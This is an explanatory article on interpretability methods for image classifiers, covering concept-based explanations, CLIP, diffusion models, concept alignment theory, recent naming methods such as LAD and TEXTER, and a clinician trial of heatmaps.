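# Named visual concepts as units for explaining image classifiers

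## Image classifiers, captions and the models that connect them

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. People who build or use one often want to know, in ordinary words, which properties of a picture drive those scores. For example, they might ask whether a classifier that labels photographs of rooms relies on chairs to identify dining rooms. Dining rooms usually contain chairs, so a classifier that responds to little else could do well on ordinary photographs but fail on a dining room with benches or a conference room full of chairs. Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues (2024) raise this question about a scene classifier in *DEPICT*. They call the presence of a chair a concept, which roughly means a property that people can name and that shows in the pixels.

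### From pixels to scores

A classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare explains that each pixel has three numbers, from 0 to 255, for its red, green and blue levels. Course notes from Seoul National University give the example of a cat picture 248 pixels wide and 400 tall, which contains 248 × 400 × 3, or 297,600, numbers. The classifier turns these into four probabilities, one each for cat, dog, hat and mug. No single number in the picture represents a recognizable feature such as the cat's whiskers.

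Most image classifiers are neural networks. A network turns pixels into scores through layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, each computed from a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before. A training program runs labelled photographs through the network and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the scores mostly agree with the labels. Ordinarily nobody specifies what any activation should stand for, so reading the weights of a trained network does not reveal whether chairs in a photograph affect its scores.

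Here, a classifier's reliance on chairs means the degree to which its performance depends on them, so measuring reliance requires a measure of performance. A common one is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen dining room a higher score than a randomly chosen room of another kind. For example, if three dining rooms score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two other rooms score 0.6 and 0.2, the dining room scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

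Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this interpretation to radiologists using one person's ratings of 109 CT scans, on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The 51 abnormal and 58 normal scans form 2,958 pairs of one abnormal and one normal scan. Counting each tie as half, the abnormal scan ranked higher in 2,642 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.893. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score doesn't change it, and nobody has to choose a cut-off above which a room counts as a dining room.

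### One photograph or a whole collection

A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as why the classifier gave one photograph a high score for "dining room". A global explanation describes what the classifier relies on in general, across thousands of photographs. Jabbour and colleagues call their explanations "dataset-level", which is more careful than "global" because the explanations hold for one classifier on one collection of pictures. A local explanation does not settle what the classifier relies on in general, because a feature can matter a great deal for a single prediction and little overall, or the other way round (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). For example, a chair might decide the score of a photograph in which the table is out of frame, but make no difference to the next thousand photographs.

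The best-known explanations of image classifiers are local: heatmaps that mark the regions of one picture that most affected the output. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) makes these heatmaps from the activations of the network's last convolutional layer, which form a stack of small maps that keep the rough layout of the picture. It computes how steeply the score for a class rises with each map, adds up the maps using those slopes as weights, and discards any negative values in the sum. The result is a coarse grid, 14 × 14 cells for two of the networks used in the paper, which is stretched over the picture.

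LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, needs no access to the network's interior. It divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them and records the classifier's score each time. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the score from the patches still visible. The patches with the largest weights form the explanation.

Pictures that explain predictions can expose a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad one to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They showed 27 people ten of its predictions, and 10 of the 27 trusted it. After the same people saw LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it, and the number who mentioned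 snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

In that experiment, though, the word "snow" came from the viewers, who recognised what LIME's patches had in common. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) object in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* that with heatmaps, somebody has to inspect the pictures one by one to reach a conclusion about a whole class. Patches also cannot isolate some properties at all. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole picture, so no choice of patches explains the label.

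To measure how much a model relies on one column of a spreadsheet across a whole dataset, one can shuffle that column's values across the rows and record how much worse the predictions become. Photographs have no equivalent column for "chair", because the same pixel position may show a chair in one photograph, a window in the next and a carpet in the third. Shuffling that pixel's values across the collection would only put a speck of unrelated colour in each photograph.

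Cutting out whole chairs and swapping them between photographs does not work either. Suppose the first photograph has four chairs around a table and the second has none. Someone must decide where to put the chairs in the second room and at what size, then invent the floor and wall that they hid in the first. The lighting may not match either. A lecture at the University of Illinois (2017) lists what a pixel's brightness depends on: the light source, the angle and material of the surface, reflections and shadows from nearby surfaces, and the camera's sensor. Chairs from a sunlit kitchen would therefore look wrong under a hotel chandelier. If the classifier then did worse, the cause might be the missing chairs or the seams and mismatched lighting.

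### Two links between text and pixels

The same exchange is easy in text. A caption can be a full sentence or a list of what the image contains. Jabbour and colleagues use lists such as "2 person, 1 couch", taken from the object labels in COCO, a public collection of photographs. Adding "1 chair" to one list and deleting it from another takes a few keystrokes, with no need to match sizes or shadows. But the room classifier accepts only pixels, so an edited caption is useless without a model that connects text to images.

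Some models connect images and text by scoring how well they match. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such model, CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts collected from the internet. CLIP has two networks. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. The match score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is near 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated.

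Training needs no labels beyond the pairing itself. Take a batch of three pairs: a dining room, a beach and a dog, each with its caption. Three images and three captions make nine combinations, of which three are real. Training raises the scores of the real ones and lowers the other six. More exactly, it treats each image as a multiple-choice question with the batch's captions as the options. If s(i, j) is the score between image i and caption j, the model's probability for caption j is

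p(j | i) = exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ),

where k runs over all captions in the batch and τ is a number, itself set in training, that controls how sharply the best match stands out. The penalty for image i is −log p(i | i), which shrinks as the true caption pulls ahead of the rest. The same calculation then runs the other way, from each caption to all the images, and training reduces the average of the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch held more than a billion combinations. They had first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, and found that route far slower.

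The finished CLIP model can classify pictures without further training. It scores a photograph against texts such as "dining room", "kitchen" and "bedroom", and the highest-scoring text becomes the label. Using only class names this way, Radford and colleagues matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs used to train ResNet-50. CLIP can therefore use any phrase as a label, including "chair", but it can only score existing pictures.

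A text-conditioned diffusion model makes a picture from a caption. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, produced early high-quality images by diffusion, without text. In training, a program adds random noise to an image step by step until almost nothing but noise remains. Because the added noise is known, the program can use it to train a network to estimate the noise in any partly noisy image. To generate a new picture, the trained network starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise it estimates, until an image is left.

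Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, made this cheaper and added the text. Their system first compresses each image into a much smaller grid (32 × 32 cells for a picture of 256 × 256 pixels, in the text-to-image version), does all the noising and denoising there, and expands the result at the end. A second network turns the caption into vectors, and at every denoising step a mechanism called cross-attention lets each position in the grid draw on the words that bear on it. In training, the network ε_θ minimises the average of

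‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ_θ(y))‖²,

where ε is the noise actually added, z_t the compressed image after t steps of noising, and τ_θ(y) the encoded caption y. (This τ_θ has nothing to do with the τ in CLIP's formula.) A caption that mentions a chair helps the network to estimate the noise over a chair, and so the words come to steer the picture. The text-to-image model had 1.45 billion parameters, and its benchmark images took 250 denoising steps each.

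The two kinds of model often work together. Many later generators use the text half of CLIP to encode the caption, as *CoCoNO* (2024) describes. Jabbour and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion, a generator that comes from Rombach and colleagues' work, to their lists of objects. Each run starts from new random noise, so one caption yields many different pictures. The caption "1 dining table, 4 chair" doesn't specify the wallpaper or the time of day, so the generator has to fill in both.

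### Concepts inside the network

Captions place a concept outside the classifier. Other researchers have looked for concepts in the activations, or have built classifiers around them.

A concept vector is a direction in a network's activations that stands for a concept. Kim and colleagues introduced a method for finding one from examples. For chairs, an analyst would gather photographs with chairs and a random set for contrast, run both through the network, record the activations at one layer, and fit a flat boundary between the two groups. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the chair side. In a toy layer with two activations, if chair photographs cluster around (3, 1) and the others around (1, 1), the vector is (1, 0).

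The next step is to measure how the "dining room" score changes when a photograph's activations move slightly in that direction. If the score rises by 0.5 per unit of the first activation and falls by 0.2 per unit of the second, its sensitivity to chairs is 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 0 = 0.5. Kim and colleagues report the share of a class's pictures for which this number is positive, such as the share of zebra pictures whose "zebra" score would rise if their activations moved slightly towards "striped". This gives a global explanation in named concepts, and some of their experiments needed only 30 example images from a search engine. The method requires access to the activations. It also produces a vector for any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, so Kim and colleagues repeat the fit, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep only concepts whose results are consistent.

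A concept bottleneck model avoids the search for concepts because its builders specify them from the start. The model predicts a list of named concepts from the image, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained one to grade arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. They trained another to identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour. Accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary networks. The best bottleneck models did slightly better on the x-rays and somewhat worse on the birds, with an error rate of 19.9% against 17.5%.

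A bottleneck model that classifies rooms might compute its "dining room" score as 0.6 × chair + 1.2 × table − 2 × bed. A photograph with a chair, a table and no bed scores 1.8. Changing the predicted value for "chair" from 1 to 0 lowers the score to 1.2. This edit changes the model's internal value but not the photograph, so it reveals something about chairs only if that value correctly indicates whether a chair is present. Koh and colleagues check this by measuring how accurately the model predicts each concept on images held back from training.

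Concept bottleneck models require labels for the concepts in their training images, and most classifiers in use have no concept layer. Jabbour and colleagues want a method that also works on those classifiers, including proprietary networks whose weights outsiders cannot read. They test it on bottleneck models because the weights on the concepts give a known order of importance to score explanations against.

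## When a word and a visual pattern pick out the same concept

If an analyst cannot see inside a classifier, the word "chair" has to control something in the pictures themselves. To set this up, Jabbour and colleagues use a text space T of captions and an image space I of pictures. An image generator g: T → I turns captions into pictures, and a concept classifier h: I → T lists the concepts in a picture.

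Each caption becomes a row of zeros and ones that marks which of the listed concepts it mentions. If the concepts are chair, table and bed, then "1 dining table, 4 chair" becomes (1, 1, 0). Suppose g generates a picture from this row, c, and h identifies the listed concepts in the picture without error. Then h returns (1, 1, 0) again, so h(g(c)) = c. Applying h first and then g loses information. Given a photograph of a particular dining room, h returns (1, 1, 0), and g then generates a dining room with different wallpaper. This loss is harmless because the maps only have to preserve the listed concepts.

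A language-tied visual concept pairs a word with a visible pattern. It must meet three conditions: people apply the word consistently, a concept classifier can recognise the pattern, and an image generator can produce it. The condition about people matters because the two models' outputs can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Suppose both models learned from the catalogue of a shop that lists its sofas as chairs. The generator would draw sofas for "chair", and the concept classifier would label them chairs, so going from word to image and back would return the original word. An analyst who then reported that a room classifier relies on chairs would mislead anyone who uses the word in its ordinary sense.

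Recognition can also work for a concept when generation fails, and vice versa. If a generator draws only smudges for "handwritten sign", editing the caption will not put a readable sign in the room, even if the concept classifier recognises real signs well. If the generator draws good signs but no model or person can reliably spot them, nobody can check that an edit worked.

A word and a visual pattern can match more or less closely. Suppose g makes 200 pictures, half of them from captions with "chair". If h reports chairs in 96 of the 100 pictures made with the word and in 3 of the 100 made without it, adding or deleting the word usually adds or removes chairs. If the counts are 60 and 40, the word has little effect on whether h reports a chair. Changing the word might then barely change a room classifier's scores, even if the classifier relies heavily on chairs. Either g or h could be at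 fault, so researchers also need to test h on photographs in which people have marked the chairs.

### Invisible properties and patterns without an outline

"Endangered animal" is a useful phrase that people apply consistently, but they do so by consulting official lists rather than the picture. A species can come off the list while every photograph of it stays the same. The round trip from phrase to image and back might still succeed, because a generator given "endangered animal" could draw a tiger, and a concept classifier trained on labelled photographs could label the image "endangered". The visible pattern would be the tiger's stripes, so any reliance the analyst measured would be reliance on tigers and a few other species.

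Zang, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts*, found many such words in the descriptions used with CLIP. Earlier researchers had asked a language model to describe each class and added the descriptions to the class names, as in "California Gull, which is a fish-eating bird". This raised accuracy, which suggested that CLIP recognised the properties. Zang and colleagues tested this by shuffling the descriptions among the classes and by removing the class names. On ImageNet, CLIP scored 71.6% with names alone, 75.0% with names and the right descriptions, 70.1% with names and random descriptions, and 22.1% with the right descriptions alone. On the collection of 200 bird species, it scored 63.5% with names and the right descriptions, and 5.3% with the descriptions alone.

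Most of the accuracy therefore came from the names. The descriptions still carried some information, since random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 0.1% accuracy. Some described visible features such as yellow legs, but others described habits, such as "fish-eating" and "nocturnal", that a photograph of a standing bird does not show.

To separate visual from non-visual words, Zang and colleagues took pictures and captions from a collection of three million pairs and computed two values for each candidate word c. X is CLIP's match score between the picture and the word. Y is 1 if a language model judges that the object in the caption has the property, and 0 otherwise. They kept the words with high mutual information between the two:

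I(c) = Σ P(x, y) log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. Suppose CLIP scores "spiky" high on exactly half the pictures, and these are exactly the ones whose captions mention something spiky. Then each value settles the other, and I(c) is 1 bit. For "popular among kids", CLIP's scores might be unrelated to the language model's judgments, which would give a value near 0.

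The filter has two weaknesses. Mutual information is just as high when CLIP's scores are exactly reversed. Also, a high value only means that something in the picture predicts the word, so "fish-eating" could pass if fish-eating birds tend to have long bills. Human raters judged 85.5% of the words on the filtered lists to be visual, compared with 66.8% and 73.8% for two earlier methods.

The filtering nevertheless made a large difference to explanations. Zang and colleagues built two bird classifiers that work from concept scores, and asked annotators whether the concepts with the most weight described the bird in the picture. The annotators agreed 24.2% of the time with unfiltered words from a language model, and 67.3% of the time with the filtered words.

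Age in a chest X-ray, one of the image types Jabbour and colleagues test, is a harder case. A radiologist cannot outline the part of the film that shows a patient is over sixty, and the label usually comes from a record, much like "endangered". But ageing changes the bones and tissues that the X-ray shows, whereas being listed as endangered does not change a tiger's coat. "Over sixty" therefore corresponds to a real visual pattern, though a loose one near the boundary, since the chests of a 59-year-old and a 61-year-old may look alike. A patient's sex likewise affects the shape of the whole chest. Like the sepia tint, these concepts are hard to mark on a heatmap, but they can still meet the three conditions because neither g nor h has to locate a concept within the picture.

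A visible pattern can also lack a word. Imagine a room classifier that responds to evenly spaced thin vertical lines, which occur in chair backs, radiators and blinds. A person could collect examples and train a concept classifier to recognise the pattern. But an image generator might not produce it reliably, because the people who wrote its training captions had no word for the pattern and rarely mentioned it. Adding "evenly spaced thin vertical lines" to a caption might add blinds, a striped wall or nothing to the image.

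### Names as knobs

Requiring that people apply a word consistently doesn't specify which people. A doctor may need an explanation that uses the word "intraepithelial", but the patient would not understand it. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives this example, along with a mathematical account of when a machine's concepts match those of a particular person.

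In this account, a person and a machine look at the same image. The factors that produced the image, such as the objects and the light, form a list G. The machine turns the image into a list of numbers M, and the person turns it into a list of named concepts H. H can differ from G. For example, a colour-blind viewer cannot distinguish some wavelengths that helped produce the image, and most people can see that an apple is red without knowing the biology that made it ripen.

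A thought experiment shows how a person can apply their own names to a machine's numbers. The person has a row of knobs, each controlling one factor in an image, and a display of those numbers. Turning the "chair" knob adds chairs to the image. If one number on the display changes in a way the person can follow, the person calls that number "chair".

Marconato and colleagues call the machine's numbers aligned if each one can be written as

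M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j),

where π(j) picks out the single factor that M_j follows, μ_j is the rule that connects them, and N_j is random noise unrelated to anything else. There must be no mixing: while that factor stays fixed, forcing the other factors to change must leave M_j alone. There must also be a consistent order: as the factor increases, the average of M_j must always rise or always fall.

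If a number is 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for pictures with zero, one, two and three chairs, and ignores everything else, it satisfies both requirements. If it also rises by 0.5 whenever a table appears, it breaks the rule against mixing, because 0.6 could mean two chairs, or a table and no chairs. If the values are instead 0.6, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3, the number depends only on chairs, but the person at the knobs could not guess how a fourth chair would change it.

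Researchers call that last number disentangled, which roughly means that it carries information about only one factor. Many researchers had treated disentanglement as a route to interpretability. Marconato and colleagues prove that disentanglement is equivalent to the rule against mixing. Alignment is stricter because it also includes the order requirement. The difference shrinks for concepts that are only present or absent, like the zeros and ones that Jabbour and colleagues use. With two values there is only one step, so the order requirement is met whenever the averages differ, and mixing is the main danger.

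To measure mixing, Marconato and colleagues adapt a quantity from earlier work. For a factor G_i and a machine number M_j, it is

E over g_i of max over g_−i of d( p(M_j | do(G_i = g_i)), p(M_j | do(G_i = g_i, G_−i = g_−i)) ),

where G_−i stands for all the other factors and d is a distance between two probability distributions. The notation "do" means that someone sets the value by force and doesn't merely observe it. In words: hold the number of chairs fixed, change everything else in the most disruptive way, and record how far M_j moves. The result is zero for a number that follows only chairs.

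Setting a concept and observing it can give very different results. Tables and chairs usually occur together in photographs because both furnish dining rooms, but someone can remove the chairs and leave the table. Some concepts cannot be separated this way. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so changing "temperature" also changes "colour". For such cases, Marconato and colleagues require the machine's numbers to reproduce the dependence. They also allow mixing within a block of concepts that belong together, such as the coordinates of an object's position, but not between unrelated concepts such as "nose shape" and "sky colour".

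Mixing can persist even when people have labelled every concept. Marconato and colleagues describe a network trained to report the shape and size of a white figure in the centre of a black background. At test time the figure moves towards one of two opposite corners, and a second program has to name the corner using only the reported shape and size. It should do no better than chance, but it can, because the reported numbers also contain information about position, a problem called concept leakage. Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned numbers cannot leak, and note that measuring how accurately a model predicts its concepts is not enough to detect leakage. In the room example from concept bottleneck models, a leaky "chair" value might also contain information about tables, so changing it from 1 to 0 would remove some of that information too.

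Alignment does not show whether the classifier uses a concept. A program could extract a "chair" value from a network's activations that matches human judgment perfectly, while the network's "dining room" score ignores it. Marconato and colleagues call the match between the extracted concepts and the network's own activations faithfulness, and treat it as a separate property. The two are still related, because alignment can reduce the number of labelled examples needed to match activations to concepts. If the activations are unaligned, finding their correspondence with ℓ yes-or-no concepts may take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples, or 1,024 for ten concepts. If they are already aligned, the number grows only in proportion to ℓ, because varying each concept once is enough.

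Whether a person can follow a rule μ_j depends on the person, and Marconato and colleagues leave that question to user studies. Most explanations also don't need perfect alignment. An explanation of why a classifier called an apple ripe requires the person and the classifier to share a meaning for "red", but not for "blue".

When an analyst edits captions, alignment has to hold in g and h rather than in the classifier under study. The analyst changes the caption, g carries out each change, and h provides the readout, so both models need to use "chair" as people do. The classifier does not need to contain any number that corresponds to "chair", since the analyst only observes how its scores respond.

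### The case for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that familiar words are the wrong tool. Their argument challenges explanation by named concepts, which Been Kim helped to establish by leading the work on concept vectors.

Their argument starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. They picture human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets. Each set contains concepts that the other lacks, and even the shared ones would probably differ on close inspection. They illustrate this with move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised top players. They suggest that the move reflected a general pattern that people have yet to understand. They also cite Schut and colleagues, who extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and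 taught them to four top grandmasters.

They describe interpretability as a communication problem. People need to refer to machine concepts and to convey their own, and a word is the most efficient way to do either. A useful word is also neither too detailed nor too vague. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too detailed, while "thing" is too vague.

Finally, Hewitt and colleagues argue that using old words makes researchers more likely to find what they hope to find. OpenAI researchers once found a single activation that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write sentiment with a subscript M, for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. By the same rule, a feature that responds mostly to chairs should be called chair_M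 until someone finds out where it differs from "chair".

They conclude that researchers should develop new words, and show one way to do this with a language model. They add a new entry to the model's vocabulary and train only the numbers for that entry. They trained one word to control the length of responses and another to control their variety. A third stands for what the model itself treats as a good response.

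Hewitt and colleagues answer four opposing views. One is that machine concepts will converge on human ones as models grow. They reply that adversarial examples, inputs with small, seemingly meaningless changes that cause large errors, will probably persist, and that machines with superhuman abilities will widen the gap between human and machine concepts. Another view is that existing words are enough, because people can combine them to describe anything new. Hewitt and colleagues grant that such a description may always exist, but say it could be as cumbersome as explaining what a house is every time one comes up. Without a short word, people also cannot easily build compounds such as "houseboat".

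The other two views would avoid the problem by going into more detail. Some researchers hope for a complete map of a network's features and their functions. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that this would scale, and note that biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system without gaining a meaningful understanding of it. Others want an exact mechanical account with as little abstraction as possible. Hewitt and colleagues respond that this approach has no obvious stopping point, since one could continue down to the atoms in the chip.

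The reply about cumbersome descriptions weakens the claim in the paper's title. If a long description in ordinary words is always possible, then existing vocabulary is inconvenient but sufficient. The paper's main premise also rests on board games and language models, and is more assumed than demonstrated. The chess study does support the paper in one respect, since the grandmasters learned concepts for which chess players had no ready word.

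For image classifiers, the objection affects some questions more than others. If a room classifier responds to evenly spaced vertical lines, an analyst can still ask how much its performance depends on chairs in the ordinary sense. Removing chairs also removes many of these lines, so performance falls, and this correctly answers the question. But the analyst may wrongly conclude that the classifier recognises chairs. No entry on the list of concepts will mention the lines, and choosing better-known words would not fix this.

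### Words for a classifier's own features

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 start from the classifier's activations and label them with ordinary words. If these methods worked completely, the existing-vocabulary objection would be much weaker for images.

In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) explain a classifier one class at a time, using Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD). For the class "cat", a language model proposes phrases such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes". Filters remove vague phrases, near-duplicates and any that contain the class name, until 25 remain. A program then lays a grid, typically 7 × 7, over each cat picture and draws a small red circle at one grid position at a time. CLIP scores how well each marked picture matches each phrase. The scores form a table S, with one row for each position in each picture and one column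 for each phrase.

The classifier has its own table A for the same positions, with one column for each feature channel (one of the stacked maps of activations described earlier). Older methods split A into two learned tables and leave people to guess what the parts mean. LAD keeps S fixed and learns only a table W, whose columns say which activations go with each phrase. It chooses the non-negative W that minimises

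½ ‖A − SWᵀ‖²,

the squared difference between the real activations and those rebuilt from the phrases. The classifier itself doesn't change.

A toy case has three image positions, two channels and two phrases, "pointy ears" and "green eyes". CLIP's scores for the phrases are (1, 0) at the cat's ear, (0, 1) at its eye and (0, 0) on the sofa behind it. The classifier's activations at those positions are (4, 1), (0, 3) and (2, 2). The best W assigns (4, 1) to "pointy ears" and (0, 3) to "green eyes". This reconstructs the activations at the ear and eye exactly but gives (0, 0) for the sofa, so neither phrase accounts for the sofa's activations.

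To explain a new picture, LAD keeps W and works backwards from the activations to the phrases, without consulting CLIP. In the toy case, a sofa with activations (2, 2) equals half of (4, 1) plus half of (0, 3), so LAD would wrongly describe it as half "pointy ears" and half "green eyes". Real classifiers have far more channels than LAD has phrases, so such an exact false match is unlikely. But the names LAD gives a new picture still depend on an association learned earlier.

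Akash and colleagues tested LAD on 500 ImageNet classes and on 364 classes from Places365, a collection of scene photographs. An insertion score measures how well the prediction recovers as the most important concepts are added back, and a deletion score measures how much it worsens as they are removed. Higher is better for both. ICE, CRAFT and FACE are earlier methods that find unnamed factors.

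| Method | Names its concepts | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion | Places365 insertion | Places365 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | yes | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| FACE | no | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| CRAFT | no | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| ICE | no | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.887 | 0.631 |

FACE did better on deletion. Akash and colleagues explain that FACE can absorb any direction in the activations that affects the decision, including ones that people cannot interpret, while LAD leaves out whatever its phrases do not cover. The gap of 0.037 on ImageNet roughly indicates how much LAD's score drops because it uses only named concepts. Doubling the list to 50 phrases per class raises LAD's deletion score to 0.953 but gives readers more phrases to consider. On photographs of the retina, where signs of disease occupy small areas, LAD beat FACE by 0.954 to 0.863.

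When Akash and colleagues let the program learn S instead of fixing it from CLIP, the deletion score on ImageNet fell from 0.902 to 0.507. The phrases therefore helped the program find directions that matter to the classifier. This does not establish that each direction has the right name, because every score in the table would stay the same if someone swapped the labels "pointy ears" and "green eyes" after fitting.

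*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) describes TEXTER, a method for explaining a single prediction in words. TEXTER picks the six neurons that contribute most to the prediction and generates a picture that activates them strongly. It then converts the classifier's activations for that picture into CLIP's vector space and looks up the closest phrases in a bank of 130. For one photograph of a cat, TEXTER returned "whisker spots", while an earlier method that used the whole photograph returned "cushions".

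For some networks, the artificial pictures work well only after an extra step. For ViT, a transformer (a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), the classifier gave only 11% of them the same label as the original photograph. When Yamauchi and colleagues added a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set, the share rose to 99%. The evidence for the phrases is weaker. Yamauchi and colleagues score the phrases by their similarity to the artificial pictures that TEXTER uses to choose them. Even with this advantage, TEXTER's phrases for ResNet-50 scored only 0.227 on CLIP similarity, against 0.205 for random phrases from the bank.

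TEXTER always returns the nearest phrases, even when none fits. For a box turtle, its output included "burrowing behavior", and for a pair of bee-eaters, "pair bonding behavior". These are the kind of non-visual words that Zang and colleagues tried to filter out. The classifier presumably responded to something visible, such as soil or two birds close together, which the phrases do not identify. TEXTER also does not describe any neurons outside the chosen six.

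*TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a cleaner test of whether the words are right. For each channel, its method finds the direction in CLIP's vector space that best separates the images that activate the channel most from those that activate it least. It adds up these directions, using the weights from a heatmap method, and selects a few words that together come close to the sum. For the test, Zhao and colleagues trained one classifier to tell cubes from balls and another to tell red from blue, using the same computer-drawn scenes and the same underlying network. In their two demonstration pictures, the heatmaps for the two classifiers were nearly identical, since both marked the object. TextCAM's top word named the shape for the shape classifier and the colour for the colour classifier in all 100 test images for each. However, it had only six words to choose from, and one of them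 was always correct.

They also trained a shape classifier on pictures in which 90% of the cubes were blue, 90% of the balls were red and 90% of the cylinders were yellow. Switching off 175 of its 2,048 channels raised its accuracy on colour-balanced pictures from 75.7% to 84.3%. But they chose those channels using a separate colour classifier, not TextCAM's words, so the gain is good evidence that the channels encoded colour but weak evidence that TextCAM names channels correctly.

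In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) find the features first and name them afterwards. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations for small patches of images, which yields 8,192 directions. They give each direction the name whose CLIP text vector is closest to it. The direction for a narrow concept such as "sailboat" may contain only what distinguishes sailboats from other boats, so they add the direction for the broader concept before looking for a name.

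They then showed people the images and regions that most activated about 1,000 of the directions, with five raters for each. The raters judged more than half of these directions to be mostly or completely consistent. The others may be jumbles or machine concepts of the kind Hewitt and colleagues describe, and we can't tell which from the ratings. The automatic names were closer to the raters' own labels than randomly drawn names were, but this is a weak test, and Wittenmayer and colleagues acknowledge that naming still needs work. A classifier built on all 8,192 directions reached 78.9% on ImageNet, against 80.2% for one built directly on CLIP's features. The full set of directions, including those that people found hard to interpret, therefore keeps most of the useful information.

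*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) most directly measures what is lost by staying close to existing words. The method converts CLIP's vectors for the picture and the class name, v and t, into concept scores using a table A, whose columns start as CLIP's vectors for phrases such as "has feathers". The new class score is calculated by multiplying the picture's score for each concept by the class name's score and adding the products, so each phrase's contribution is visible. Training balances keeping the columns of A close to their phrases against reproducing CLIP's original predictions.

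With almost all the weight on the phrases, accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet was 37.7%, compared with 70.6% for CLIP. With equal weights, it was 69.9%. With a weight of 100 on reproducing CLIP, it matched CLIP's accuracy, but irrelevant phrases began to appear in the explanations. On the full ImageNet, the method scored about five percentage points below CLIP. This gap could arise even with no words missing, because the new score, vAAᵀtᵀ, matches CLIP's own score, vtᵀ, exactly if AAᵀ is the identity matrix, and even a complete collection of English phrases needn't have that property. Training reproduces CLIP more closely by moving the columns of A away from the phrases that label them, without changing the labels.

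## The argument for explaining classifiers in named concepts

A word that reliably matches a visible pattern makes it possible to explain a classifier in named concepts. Whether such explanations are worth having is a separate question. The usual case for them has four premises:

1. People understand and use named concepts better than heatmaps.
2. A named concept is the same unit in every image, so an analyst can add up its importance over a whole dataset.
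3. Text is easy to edit, so an analyst can test a claim about a concept by changing the concept.
4. The list of concepts contains what the classifier uses.

If all four hold, a ranked list of concepts tells people what a classifier relies on, in terms they can act on. Jabbour and colleagues' method depends on text being easy to edit. They offer the claim about people only as a hypothesis, which is that heatmaps fall short partly because they consist of pixels and so leave more mental work to the reader.

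### How well people use heatmaps and concepts

Jabbour, Sjoding, Wiens and colleagues had already tested heatmaps on clinicians in a trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, which Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants tried to find the cause of patients' respiratory failure from written cases that included chest X-rays. They diagnosed two cases unaided and six with the help of a model that rated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half of the clinicians also received heatmaps of the X-rays. The researchers deliberately biased the model for three of the six cases, for example towards pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

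Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. The difference between those two drops (2.3 points before rounding) has a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the trial doesn't show that heatmaps helped clinicians recover from the bias.

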